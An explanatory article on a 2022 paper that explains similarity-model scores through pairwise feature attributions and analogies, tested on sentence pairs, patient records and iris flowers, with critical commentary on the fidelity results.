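# Explaining why a model judges two inputs similar: the feature attributions and analogies of Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar, Wei and Tariq

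## Similarity models and why their scores need explaining

A similarity model is a machine-learning model that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar, or how far apart, they are. The inputs can be two sentences, two photographs of faces, two signatures or the records of two patients. The number comes without a reason. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) proposed two ways to explain it and tried them on pairs of sentences, patients and flowers. "Similarity learner" is their name for a similarity model. "Model agnostic" means that the methods need only the model's outputs, so they work with any kind of similarity model.

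### Embeddings and cosine distance

Many similarity models first turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and then compare the embeddings. *ExplainLFS* (2024), which presents a method for explaining image-similarity networks, describes similarity learning as training a model to place the embeddings of similar examples close together and those of dissimilar examples far apart. The sentence model that Ramamurthy and colleagues explain, Google's universal sentence encoder, represents each sentence with 512 numbers. A reader would learn nothing from looking at these numbers because no single number has an agreed meaning.

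The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is by the angle between them. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists. The result is the cosine similarity, and one minus the result is the cosine distance:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and take $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$. The products of their matching entries add up to $12 + 12 = 24$, and each vector has length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so the cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$ and the cosine distance is 0.04. For $u$ and $w = (4, -3)$, the products cancel and the cosine distance is 1. Cosine distance does not depend on the vectors' lengths. In a straight line, the point $(6, 8)$ is 5 units from $u$ and $v$ is only about 1.4 units from $u$, but the cosine distance between $(6, 8)$ and $u$ is zero because they point the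 same way.

The universal sentence encoder gives "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" a cosine distance of 0.38, which corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees between their 512-dimensional vectors. The distance alone does not show whether it results from both sentences mentioning musical instruments, from their sharing five of six words, or from something else.

### What depends on such scores

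Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues give health care as their main example. A model that finds patients similar to the one a doctor is treating can help with diagnosis and treatment, but the deep models that measure similarity best are so complex that they are hard to trust. The paper also lists face recognition, signature verification and matching search queries as uses.

In face recognition a match can put someone in jail. A federal judge in Kentucky refused in November 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit against a detective accused of relying solely on a face match to identify a check fraud suspect, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested the plaintiff in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing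 more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Corroboration is a different thing from explanation, and no account of why two faces scored as similar would have placed the man at the bank. It might have told an investigator how much weight the match could bear. (The 2022 methods cover text and tables; photographs would need other features than words or patient attributes.)

The use of similarity models has probably grown most since 2022 in search, particularly search carried out by language models. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) calls text embeddings a backbone of many AI systems and lists retrieval-augmented generation among their uses. In this method, a language model answers from passages that a search step has fetched. *Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes the steps. A program cuts the documents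 into chunks of typically a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding. When a question arrives, typically the same encoder embeds it, a search finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings, and the language model reads them. An AI agent may repeat the search and reading many times for one question. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) lists medical diagnosis, teaching and customer support among the applications. Recommendation systems also compare embeddings. The one in *Enhancing Sequential Recommendation with World Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) finds the users and items with the highest cosine similarity to a given user or item and averages their embeddings.

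Retrieval lets a user trace a language model's answer back to its source documents, which Sunil and colleagues argue makes the model more transparent. But the sources alone don't explain why those passages ranked above thousands of others. Hua and Xiao point out that a passage can be very similar to a question, contain nothing useful for answering it, and even derail the model's reasoning. Some failures come from the geometry of the embeddings. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits how many different sets of top results a system can return. They also built a dataset of very simple queries on which the best embedding models of the time failed.

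Experiments also show that similarity scores can depend on the wrong features. Opitz and colleagues report a 2023 study by Nikolaev and Padó, who built sentences to fixed patterns and found that shared nouns for the participants affected the models' scores more than shared predicates did. They also report a 2024 experiment in which most retrieval models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. Someone who sees only the score cannot detect either fault. A high score might reflect shared meaning, a shared topic, relevance to a question or overlapping words, and Opitz and colleagues complain that a single number doesn't distinguish between these. They add that operators in sensitive fields may have to justify such outputs, perhaps in a legal setting.

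### Black boxes, local explanations and LIME

In this literature, a black box is a model that the explainer can query but cannot look inside. This may be because a company offers its model only as a service, or because the available inspection tools do not fit that type of model. Many attribution methods, for instance, rely on differentiating through a neural network, so they do not work on a model built from decision trees. Other methods use the model's internals when they are available. *Xetrieval* (2026) does this for search by breaking the embeddings of a query and a document into features with verbal descriptions, then explaining the score by the features active in both. Ramamurthy and colleagues require less access and, as a result, can say less about the mechanism.

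They also limit themselves to local explanations, which account for a single output rather than the whole model. They argue that people mostly want to understand decisions about themselves, and that building a simple approximation of an entire complex model is much harder. A local explanation can still reveal a general fault, such as a model's reliance on an irrelevant or unfair attribute for some group of inputs.

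The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It starts from one input and makes perturbations, slightly altered copies. With text, this means dropping or masking some of the words. It then queries the black box on every copy, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple linear model to the answers. If $f$ is the black box, $z_i$ a perturbed copy, $\bar z_i$ a list of ones and zeros that marks which words the copy still contains, and $w_i$ the weight of the copy, LIME looks for the coefficients $a$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

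$$\sum_i w_i \left( f(z_i) - b - a^T \bar z_i \right)^2$$

The weight of each copy falls exponentially with its distance from the original. The coefficients serve as the explanation, since each one estimates how much the presence of its word raises or lowers the output. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The soup was cold" a 20% chance of being favorable, removing "cold" raises that to 60%, and removing any other word changes nothing. LIME would then assign "cold" a coefficient of around −0.4 and the other words coefficients near zero. This is a feature attribution, which divides the output among the input features. It holds only for inputs close to this review, and it depends on how the perturbations were made.

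LIME treats one input at a time, but it can be applied to a pair. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) uses it to look for passages where two sentences differ in meaning. However, a similarity score depends on how two inputs interact, and LIME's linear model adds up separate contributions. Opitz and colleagues conclude that pairs need specialized methods, and Ramamurthy and colleagues had already developed theirs for the same reason.

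### What would count as a reason

A black box $\delta_{BB}$ takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns a distance $\delta_{BB}(x_1, x_2)$, where a smaller number means more similar. Ramamurthy and colleagues do not require this number to satisfy all the mathematical rules for a distance, such as the rule that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The problem is to say what would count as a reason for the number 0.38, given the two sentences about the harp and the keyboard.

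An explanation of a similarity score has to be faithful to the model, whether or not the model is right about the world, and it has to be something a person can use. A printout of the encoder's arithmetic would be complete, but nobody could use it. "Both men are making music" is easy to understand but might be false of the model, which could be responding only to the words the sentences share. A fair test of both requirements is whether the model's score can be roughly predicted, either from the explanation directly or by a person who has read it. The explanation also has to describe how the two sentences relate, because the score belongs to the pair and a list of what matters in each sentence alone can't account for it.

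One kind of explanation is a feature attribution for pairs, which divides the distance between the two inputs among the words or patient attributes in which they differ. The other is an analogy-based explanation, which shows other pairs, possibly on quite different subjects, whose members are related in a similar way and are a similar distance apart according to the black-box model.

Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Amit Dhurandhar contributed equally to the work, which they wrote with Dennis Wei, also of IBM Research, and Zaid Bin Tariq, an intern from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. At the time, they knew of only a few earlier methods for explaining similarity models, chiefly for images. Dhurandhar had previously worked on contrastive explanations, which justify a classifier's answer partly by what is absent from the input. His first contrastive method, from 2018, required complete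 access to a differentiable model such as a neural network. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) presented a method for tabular data that only needs to query the model. The 2022 paper also treats the model as a black box, but explains its judgments about pairs of inputs rather than single inputs.

The work of Ramamurthy and colleagues seems to have remained a preprint. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it as one, and it is not among the 33 publications from the field's conferences and journals on ML Anthology's author page for Amit Dhurandhar.

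### Three test beds

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues ran their experiments on three datasets, each with its own black-box similarity model. The models vary considerably in quality, which matters when interpreting the results.

The first dataset, the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark (STS), has 8,628 sentence pairs with reference scores from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for equivalence. The group converted each score $s$ into a distance, $(5 - s)/5$, so a pair with a score of 4 has a true distance of 0.2. The black box is the cosine distance between the two sentences' embeddings from the universal sentence encoder. Its distances have a correlation of 0.787 with the true ones and differ from them by 0.177 on average, a little under one point on the original scale. The group found this distance competitive with published results on the benchmark without training a further model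 on top of the embeddings. The dataset is split into 5,749 training pairs, 1,500 validation pairs and 1,379 test pairs, and the explanations concern test pairs.

The group took its patient data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) of the US Department of Health and Human Services, using a panel interviewed five times in 2014 and 2015. After removing everyone without a healthcare visit, the researchers had 11,136 records with 32 categorical features, including demographic and socioeconomic details, diagnoses, physical limitations and how healthy people felt. They trained a random forest of 500 decision trees to predict the log-transformed number of visits. Each tree uses a series of questions to sort a patient into one of 50 end points, called leaves. A patient's leaf embedding records which leaf the patient reaches in each tree, and the black-box distance is the distance between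 two patients' embeddings. Two patients are therefore close if the forest sorts them alike, which means they are similar in their predicted use of health care. A doctor looking for a comparable clinical case might want a different measure. The survey contains no true similarity scores for patients, so the researchers could check only the forest's predictions, which account for about 38% of the variation in visits.

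The third dataset, Iris, contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and two flowers count as similar if they belong to the same species. The group split the flowers into five folds for cross-validation, which gave an average of 4,560 training pairs and 435 test pairs per split. The black box is a small Siamese network, made of two copies of a one-layer network with the same weights, one for each flower. It was trained to bring similar pairs together and push dissimilar ones apart. Its distances have a correlation of only 0.370 (± 0.164) with the true ones and are off by 0.400 on average. If the true distances are 0 for the same species and 1 for different species, a rule that always answered 1 would do better, with an average error of about 0.33, because about a third of all pairs in the collection are from the same species. Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the network's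 poor performance to the small number of examples. An explanation can still be faithful to this network, but a botanist would learn little about irises from it.

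## Explaining a pair by its features: two sentences and two patients

Joining two inputs into one long input and running LIME on it can fail to explain the distance between them, even when there is only one yes/no feature. Let $x$ be 1 if the first input has the feature and 0 otherwise, let $y$ be the same for the second input, and suppose the distance is 0 when the inputs agree and 1 when they differ. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the distance by 1 if $y = 0$ and lowers it by 1 if $y = 1$. These effects cancel over the four possible cases, as do those of $y$, so the best linear fit is the constant 0.5. This fit is off by 0.5 in every case and gives the feature no importance, although the feature alone determines the distance. The quadratic expression $(x-y)^2$ equals the distance in all four cases.

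LIME can do better than this because it gives more weight to copies near the original pair, but then its coefficients are hard to interpret. Near a pair with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the formula $x - y$ gives the correct distance in three of the four cases and −1 in the fourth. Near a pair in which both inputs have the feature, $2 - x - y$ gives the correct distance in three cases and 2 in the fourth. The feature's two coefficients therefore have opposite signs near the first pair and the same sign near the second. Ramamurthy and colleagues see no principled way to combine them into one importance.

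The same problem comes up with images. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues give the example of two clothing photographs that count as similar if both show a special button or neither does. Masking the button in one photograph lowers the similarity, and masking it in both raises it again. Their method, SANE, pairs a map of the important image regions with an attribute such as "golden". They generally got better maps when they altered only one of the two images.

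A linear explanation makes more sense if only one input varies, but it answers a narrower question. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2022), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, call such explanations first-order. Their second-order explanations link parts of one image to parts of the other. Opitz and colleagues argue that similarity models require second-order methods because these models multiply the two embeddings to compute the score.

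### A distance function fitted to one pair

Ramamurthy and colleagues approximate the black box near a pair by another, much simpler distance, which they call a Mahalanobis distance:

$$\delta_I(x,y) = \sum_{j,k} A_{jk}\, (\bar x_j - \bar y_j)(\bar x_k - \bar y_k)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ describe the two inputs by features a person can read. For a sentence, these are the same ones and zeros for words as in LIME. $A$ is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal entry $A_{jj}$ sets how much a difference in feature $j$ adds to the distance, and the off-diagonal entry $A_{jk}$ adjusts the total when the inputs differ in both $j$ and $k$. $A$ must be positive semidefinite, so the formula never gives a negative distance.

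To find $A$, the method makes altered copies $(x_i, y_i)$ of the pair, asks the black box for the distance of each, and solves a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\min_{A \succeq 0} \sum_i w_i \left( \delta_{BB}(x_i, y_i) - \delta_I(x_i, y_i) \right)^2$$

The predicted distance is linear in the entries of $A$, so the problem is convex and any local minimum a solver finds is also a global one. The weight $w_i$ is the sum of two LIME weights, one per input, so a copy that changes only one of the two inputs keeps at least half the maximum weight.

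For sentences, the method drops words at random. For flowers, it draws new measurements from a normal distribution around the original ones. Changing a patient's attributes at random produces implausible patients, so the group trained logistic regressions to predict each attribute from all the others. They then drew new values from the predicted probabilities, after slightly raising the probability of the patient's actual value.

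This is the full-matrix method, FbFull. The diagonal version, FbDiag, sets every off-diagonal entry to zero, so the predicted distance is a sum of separate, nonnegative terms. The group also capped the number of nonzero terms at five for sentences, ten for patients and four for flowers. FbDiag's explanations are easier to read and faster to compute. Those for the patients took about two hours on 50 cores, compared with about five for FbFull.

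### The harp and the keyboard

"A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" differ in two words, so $\bar x - \bar y$ is 1 for "harp", −1 for "keyboard" and 0 for everything else. Only four terms of the formula survive. Suppose that $A$ has 0.30 on the diagonal for each of the two words and 0.11 in the two off-diagonal places (all of these numbers are invented). Then the distance is

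$$0.30 + 0.30 - 2 \times 0.11 = 0.38$$

"Harp" and "keyboard" each add 0.30 to the distance because each appears in only one sentence. Because one word replaces the other, their joint contribution reduces the distance by 0.22. Each word's row sums to 0.19. In the real matrix, too, negative off-diagonal contributions partly offset the diagonal ones. Ramamurthy and colleagues presume that this is because a harp and a keyboard are somewhat similar, both being musical instruments.

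The fit does not establish this, though it is plausible. If a copy drops "harp" from the first sentence, the pair differs only in "keyboard", so the black-box distance of that copy determines how much "keyboard" adds to the distance. Dropping "keyboard" determines what "harp" adds in the same way. The discount is the sum of these two amounts minus the actual distance. It appears whenever two differences together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, which may well happen with unrelated words.

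Another of the paper's examples suggests that it does. One sentence includes "it depends on what you want to do next", and the other is "I guess it depends on what you're going to do". FbFull finds a discount between "next" and "going", and the group notes that both words indicate future action. But it also finds one between "next" and "guess", which share no such meaning. A direct test would be to replace "keyboard" with a noun that has nothing to do with music and see whether the discount shrinks.

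FbDiag adds a fixed amount for each word that differs, so it cannot represent two differences that together add less than the sum of their separate effects. With the invented numbers, the total would have to be 0.30 when one word differs and 0.38 when both do. If the three cases count equally, the least-squares fit is about 0.23 per word, which gives the original pair 0.45 instead of 0.38.

### Two pairs of patients

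FbDiag overestimates the distance in both of the patient pairs that the paper works through. In the first pair, one patient has private insurance and a low family income, and the other has only public insurance and falls in the lowest income category. Their other attributes are the same, and the black-box distance is only 0.022. FbFull predicts 0.078, an error of 0.056, which is about twice its average error on patients. FbDiag predicts 0.255, an error of 0.233. FbFull's largest contributions are 0.062 for private insurance and 0.028 for the lowest income category, while FbDiag attributes 0.201 to public insurance alone.

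The second pair has a black-box distance of 0.584. One patient is white, uninsured and on a middle income, and reports excellent mental health. The other is non-white, privately insured and on a high income, and reports very good mental health. They also differ in joint pain and smoking status. FbFull predicts 0.584, matching the black box to three decimals, and FbDiag predicts 0.661. The two methods give quite different reasons:

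| FbFull | Contribution | FbDiag | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: white | 0.184 | Insurance: private | 0.369 |
| Insurance: none | 0.137 | Smoking: not a current smoker | 0.192 |
| Joint pain | 0.121 | Race: non-white | 0.037 |
| Smoking: inapplicable | 0.116 | Income: high | 0.032 |

FbFull's full list adds up to 0.852 rather than 0.584, so the paper seems to have left out the negative contributions. How a method splits an attribute's contribution between its categories also means little. When two patients differ in race, "white" and "non-white" always change together, so the fit can determine only their joint effect.

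Someone auditing the model for racial bias would draw opposite conclusions from the two columns. Ramamurthy and colleagues prefer FbFull's account, arguing that insurance is probably not the overwhelming reason for the distance when the patients also differ in race and several health variables. That assumes the forest measures distance in a sensible way, which it may not. FbFull's exact match on the total is better evidence, but many other divisions of 0.584 would match it equally well. Changing one patient's race, leaving everything else alone and querying the forest again would be more informative. With access to the trees, one could more systematically measure how often scrambling one feature moves a record to a different leaf, as *RFX-Fuse* (2026) does.

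### How good is the fit?

The group measured fit in two ways. Infidelity is the average absolute gap between the black-box distance of a pair and the distance the pair's own explanation predicts. Generalized infidelity is the same gap when the explanation comes from the nearest neighbouring test pair. Besides LIME, the comparison includes Joint Search LIME, which Hamilton and four colleagues proposed in 2021 to find the region of a retrieved image that corresponds to a region of the query image. Joint Search LIME fits $\bar x^T A \bar y$ with no constraint on $A$. Lower numbers are better, and the best in each row is in bold.

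| Measure | Dataset | FbFull | FbDiag | LIME | Joint Search LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Iris | 0.100 | 0.187 | 0.122 | **0.026** |
| | MEPS | 0.027 | 0.102 | 0.164 | **0.016** |
| | STS | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.169 | **0.000** |
| Generalized infidelity | Iris | **0.676** | 0.922 | 1.093 | 1.208 |
| | MEPS | 0.178 | **0.140** | 0.192 | 0.150 |
| | STS | **0.245** | 0.257 | 0.462 | 0.321 |

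FbFull's near-zero infidelity on sentences, 0.001, is only weak evidence that its explanations are accurate. The group used just 10 altered copies per sentence pair. The harp pair has six distinct words, and a symmetric six-by-six matrix has 21 free entries, so 10 measurements can't determine it. The semidefinite constraint and a very small penalty on the size of the entries narrow the choice, but quite different matrices could still fit about equally well, and they might attribute the distance to different words. The problem is worse for longer sentences. Infidelity also checks only one number per explanation, the distance between the two sentences being explained.

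The other datasets fit this reading. Iris has four measurements, so $A$ has 10 free entries, and the group used 100 copies. It is the only dataset with more copies than free entries, and the one FbFull fits worst. The patient dataset has 32 attributes with at least two categories each, so $A$ has at least 2,080 free entries, but the group used only 200 copies. The group also fitted a single matrix to the whole sentence dataset, using 500 words. Its infidelity was 0.015, much better than FbDiag's 0.077, but it had 125,250 free entries for 8,628 pairs.

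Generalized infidelity is the harder test. On sentences, FbFull's error rises from 0.001 to 0.245, and the correlation between its predictions and the black box's falls from 0.999 to 0.340. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable, since a matrix for the harp pair has entries only for the six words in those two sentences. On Iris, every method has an average error above 0.5. Predicting 0.5 every time would do better, because all the black-box distances lie between 0 and 1 and the error could never exceed 0.5.

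Either FbFull or FbDiag has the lowest generalized infidelity on each dataset, but on MEPS FbFull's is 0.028 higher than Joint Search LIME's. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that Joint Search LIME overfits because nothing constrains its matrix, which seems right given how much worse it does on generalized infidelity than on infidelity. They also credit their own methods' results to the Mahalanobis distance being a metric, which is more doubtful. Their formula squares the usual Mahalanobis distance, and squaring can break the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With the invented harp numbers, the direct distance from a sentence with neither instrument to one with both is $0.30 + 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.82$, but the distance through a sentence with only the harp is $0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60$. FbDiag does satisfy the rule on yes/no features, yet it generalizes better than FbFull on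 patients and slightly worse on sentences.

### Methods that use the encoder's internals

An explainer with access to the encoder's internals can divide the similarity score among features without fitting a substitute model. BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced for images, works backwards through the network for each number in the embedding, distributing relevance at each layer among that layer's inputs. Multiplying the results for the two inputs and adding the products over all the numbers in the embedding gives a score for each pair of features, one from each input.

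Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to modern language encoders and tested it on a task with a known answer. They trained a model to count the nouns two sentences share, so that only matching nouns should matter. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones. Comparing the embeddings of individual tokens reached 0.67, and using the raw second derivatives reached 0.62. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues ran no such test, so it is unclear how often FbFull credits the right words.

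*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) instead uses integrated Jacobians. The method moves in small steps from a blank reference text to the real one and averages how sensitive the embedding is to each token along the way. Combining the averages for two sentences gives a token-by-token table whose entries add up to the similarity score, so a user can measure the approximation error directly. The exact version requires modifying and retraining the encoder, which lowered the best model's correlation with human ratings from 87.6 to 85.9 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). A later approximate version works on unmodified encoders. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians with CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space.

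Work by Möller and colleagues suggests that short lists of important words can be unreliable. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. It fell below 5 points only when they included at least 78% of the pairs. They didn't study the universal sentence encoder, but if it spreads its score as widely, FbDiag's maximum of five words leaves out a lot.

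These internal methods require more computation per pair. According to Opitz and colleagues, they need a backward pass through the network for every embedding dimension of each input, which would be 1,024 passes for an encoder with 512 dimensions. FbFull used only 10 altered copies of a sentence pair, although so few copies determine the matrix poorly. The internal methods also do not work on the random forest behind the patient distances. Opitz and colleagues think no method is guaranteed to be faithful, and they recommend treating the results of several methods as separate pieces of evidence.

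### Later black-box methods

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, fix one input and mask random parts of the other, by default 1,000 times. They rank the masks by the distance between the two inputs, keep the 10% at each end and subtract one group from the other to get a map. When they compare a photograph of a bee with one of a fly, the map shows that the bee's wings bring the two closer and its stripes push them apart. Fixing one input avoids the button problem, but the map can't show which part of the fly the wings correspond to.

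Their experiments also show how much an explanation can depend on the perturbations. When they compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle" and left at most a tenth of the image visible, the map highlighted the wheels. With a fifth or more visible, it highlighted the body of the car. FbFull's random word dropping might be just as sensitive, which could easily be tested by trying several dropping rates on one sentence pair.

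Dhurandhar, Wei, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues later developed MExGen, which uses perturbation-based attribution to trace a language model's generated text back to parts of its input.

*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) still describes work on explaining similarity as limited, and proposes ranking whole concepts, rather than pixels, by their effect on the score. FIxLIP is probably the later method closest to FbFull. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies this existing framework to a model that matches images with text. FIxLIP masks image patches and words, queries the model, and uses weighted least squares to fit a constant, a term for each patch or word, and a term for each pair of them. FbFull subtracts one input's features from the other's, which is impossible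 here because an image patch and a word are not values of the same feature.

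## Explaining a pair by other pairs: soccer on the beach

A feature attribution can only use features chosen beforehand, such as words. But a model may place two sentences a certain distance apart because one gives more background than the other, a relation that is not itself a word. An analogy can convey this relation by showing other pairs that are related in the same way.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, made the general case for explaining by analogy, using a dataset of 172 mathematics journals graded by quality. The usual explanation by example would be that a journal got a B because another with similar figures also got a B. The journal's manager might reply that the small difference between the two should have earned an A. An analogy addresses that difference by using three other journals. Journal $a$, graded A, differs from $b$, graded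 B, just as $c$, graded A, differs from the manager's journal $d$. If $a$ and $b$ differ only in that $a$ publishes 100 more articles a year, the manager learns that publishing 100 fewer articles can lower a grade from A to B.

Hüllermeier measures how well four journals fit this pattern by scaling each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and computing $1 - |(a-b)-(c-d)|$, or 0 if the two differences have opposite signs. With scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is 0.9. The strength of the analogy is the average over all criteria. A similar example has to be near the case it explains, and the data may not contain one, but the journals in an analogy can be anywhere in the data, and 172 journals give about five million ordered triples to choose from.

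Hüllermeier thought analogies suited rankings even better than grades, because a ranking is already about a pair, as is a similarity score. If a similar pair is used to explain a pair of sentences, each sentence has to resemble its counterpart, but an analogous pair can be about something else. Hüllermeier called the evidence anecdotal and left open which analogy explains a prediction best, how to choose a good set of analogies, and whether they help people. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues answer the first two questions with a formula and test the third with 41 people.

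### The formula

Let $x = (x_1, x_2)$ be the pair to explain. Analogy-based explanation (AbE) chooses $k$ pairs $z_1, \dots, z_k$ from a dataset so as to minimize

$$\sum_i \left(\delta_{BB}(z_i) - \delta_{BB}(x)\right)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i D(z_i, x) - \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} \delta_{\min}^2(z_i, z_j)$$

The squared gap in black-box distance favors pairs that the model considers about as far apart as the input pair. $D$ measures whether the two pairs are related in the same way. It takes the difference between the embeddings of the two members of each pair and compares the directions of these differences:

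$$D(z, x) = 1 - \cos\left(\phi(z_2) - \phi(z_1),\; \phi(x_2) - \phi(x_1)\right)$$

The embedding $\phi$ need not come from the black box. $D$ is 0 when the differences point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

The remaining term rewards diversity. To compute $\delta_{\min}$, the method matches the members of one chosen pair with those of another, adds up the black-box distances between the matched members, and keeps the matching with the smaller total. A repeated pair therefore adds nothing to this term, even in reverse order. The group hopes diversity will rule out false explanations. If two patients count as similar and have the same disease, the reason might still be their similar incomes. Showing other pairs who share a disease but have very different incomes makes that explanation less likely.

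The full formula can also favor pairs that the feature-based explanation assigns a similar distance. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues gave this part a weight of zero in all their experiments to judge the analogies separately, so those experiments did not test the link between the two methods.

For sentences they set $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. They chose these weights partly for how well the analogies matched the black-box distances and partly for how intuitive a random sample of analogies looked, so, unsurprisingly, many of the published examples look sensible. The weights also make direction matter a great deal. A candidate whose distance is off by 0.19 incurs a penalty of only $0.19^2 = 0.036$, and a cosine that is higher by 0.07 makes up for it.

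The search is greedy. It first picks the pair with the lowest objective value. It then repeatedly picks the pair with the lowest value after subtracting a bonus for differing from the pairs already chosen, until it has $k$ pairs. For sentences, the candidates come from the 1,500 validation pairs.

### Removing one term at a time

The group illustrates the formula with "A group of men play soccer on the beach" and "A group of boys are playing soccer on the beach", which have a black-box distance of 0.111. These are the pairs chosen by the full formula and by versions that lack one term:

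| Version | Chosen pairs and their black-box distances |
|---|---|
| Full formula | People / children making snow angels (0.104); a sad man / a man jumping over a stream (0.114); a woman putting flour on meat, in two wordings (0.133) |
| No distance term | A woman / a girl bungee jumping (0.045); a man aiming a gun / a boy playing on a toy phone (0.726); religious people / a group of people outdoors (0.291) |
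| No direction term | A woman / a person painting a building (0.011); a large sale of Apple servers, in two wordings (0.363); a boy taking a test, in two wordings (0.111) |
| No diversity term | The snow angels (0.104); the stream (0.114); the stream again, in reverse order (0.114) |

The direction term seems to pick up the change from adults to children. That change appears in the snow angels pair and, when the distance term is removed, in the bungee jumpers pair and the pair about the man with the gun and the boy with the phone. The last pair shows why the distance term is needed. The man becomes a boy, but everything else changes too, and the model places the two sentences far apart. Removing the direction term instead brings in the server sale, which has nothing to do with people engaged in an activity.

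This is a single example, and one result is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Without the direction term, the greedy search should begin with the pair whose distance is closest to 0.111. The pair about the test has a distance of exactly 0.111 but is listed third, after pairs at 0.011 and 0.363.

### How well the analogies match the score

To compute infidelity for analogies, Ramamurthy and colleagues treat the average black-box distance of the chosen pairs as a prediction. They compare AbE with two baselines. The first, DirSim, uses only the direction term. For the second, they use ProtoDash, an existing method for selecting representative examples, to pick examples for each input separately, and then pair the examples in order. AbE has the lowest error on all three datasets. Its error grows with the number of analogies on the sentence and flower datasets and falls very slightly on the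 patient dataset.

AbE leads partly because it uses the input pair's distance to select pairs with similar distances, while the baselines don't take that distance into account. A method that ignored the content and took the three pairs with the closest distances would do even better on this measure, but it would explain nothing. The result does show that AbE's direction and diversity terms don't move the selected pairs' distances too far from the input pair's.

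The two patient pairs from the previous section give a mixed picture:

| Black-box distance | AbE | DirSim | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.046 | **0.042** | 0.383 |
| 0.584 | **0.623** | 0.407 | 0.776 |

DirSim is slightly closer on the first pair, although the group found AbE's choices more diverse. ProtoDash's 0.383 is the average of one very small distance and two very large ones, so none of its three analogies has a distance near that average.

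AbE's averages can mislead in the same way. The harp and keyboard pair has a distance of 0.38, and its three analogies have distances of 0.40, 0.19 and 0.59. Their mean is 0.39, which is very close, but two of the three are off by about 0.2. The pair at 0.19 is "Women are running" and "Two women are running". It is also DirSim's top choice, and the direction term is probably why it was chosen. The pair at 0.59 is two statements about which players a cricket team can pick. Scoring each analogy separately would give an average error of 0.14 instead of 0.01.

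The remaining harp analogy is more informative. It pairs a guy playing hackysack with a man playing a keyboard, at a distance of 0.40. Ramamurthy and colleagues take it to show that the playing matters more than what is played. It also casts doubt on their reading of the feature attribution, in which the harp and the keyboard partly offset each other because both are musical instruments. Replacing the harp with hackysack, a sport, barely increases the distance, and some of that increase may come from "guy" replacing "man". This is only one pair, but it comes close to testing their reading.

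### Does a direction represent a relation?

If $c$ is the cosine between the two differences, reversing the order of one pair changes $D$ from $1 - c$ to $1 + c$. With $c = 0.6$, the direction penalty would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. But the cosine distance between two sentences is the same in either order, so the order should not matter.

It does matter in the paper's lead example. The input is two sentences about chaos that has let foreign companies log and fish without proper monitoring, with a distance of 0.19. The first sentence also mentions a "dolphin scheme". The analogy, at 0.21, is two sentences about Singapore as the twelfth-largest trading partner of the United States, and the second adds that Singapore is a small city-state. The group concludes that the model is responding to the extra context in one of the sentences. However, the extra context is in the first sentence of the input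 and the second sentence of the analogy. If the differences represented added context, they would point in opposite directions and the formula would penalize the pair. (Another analogy for the same input, about the American Anglican Council, does have the extra detail in its first sentence.)

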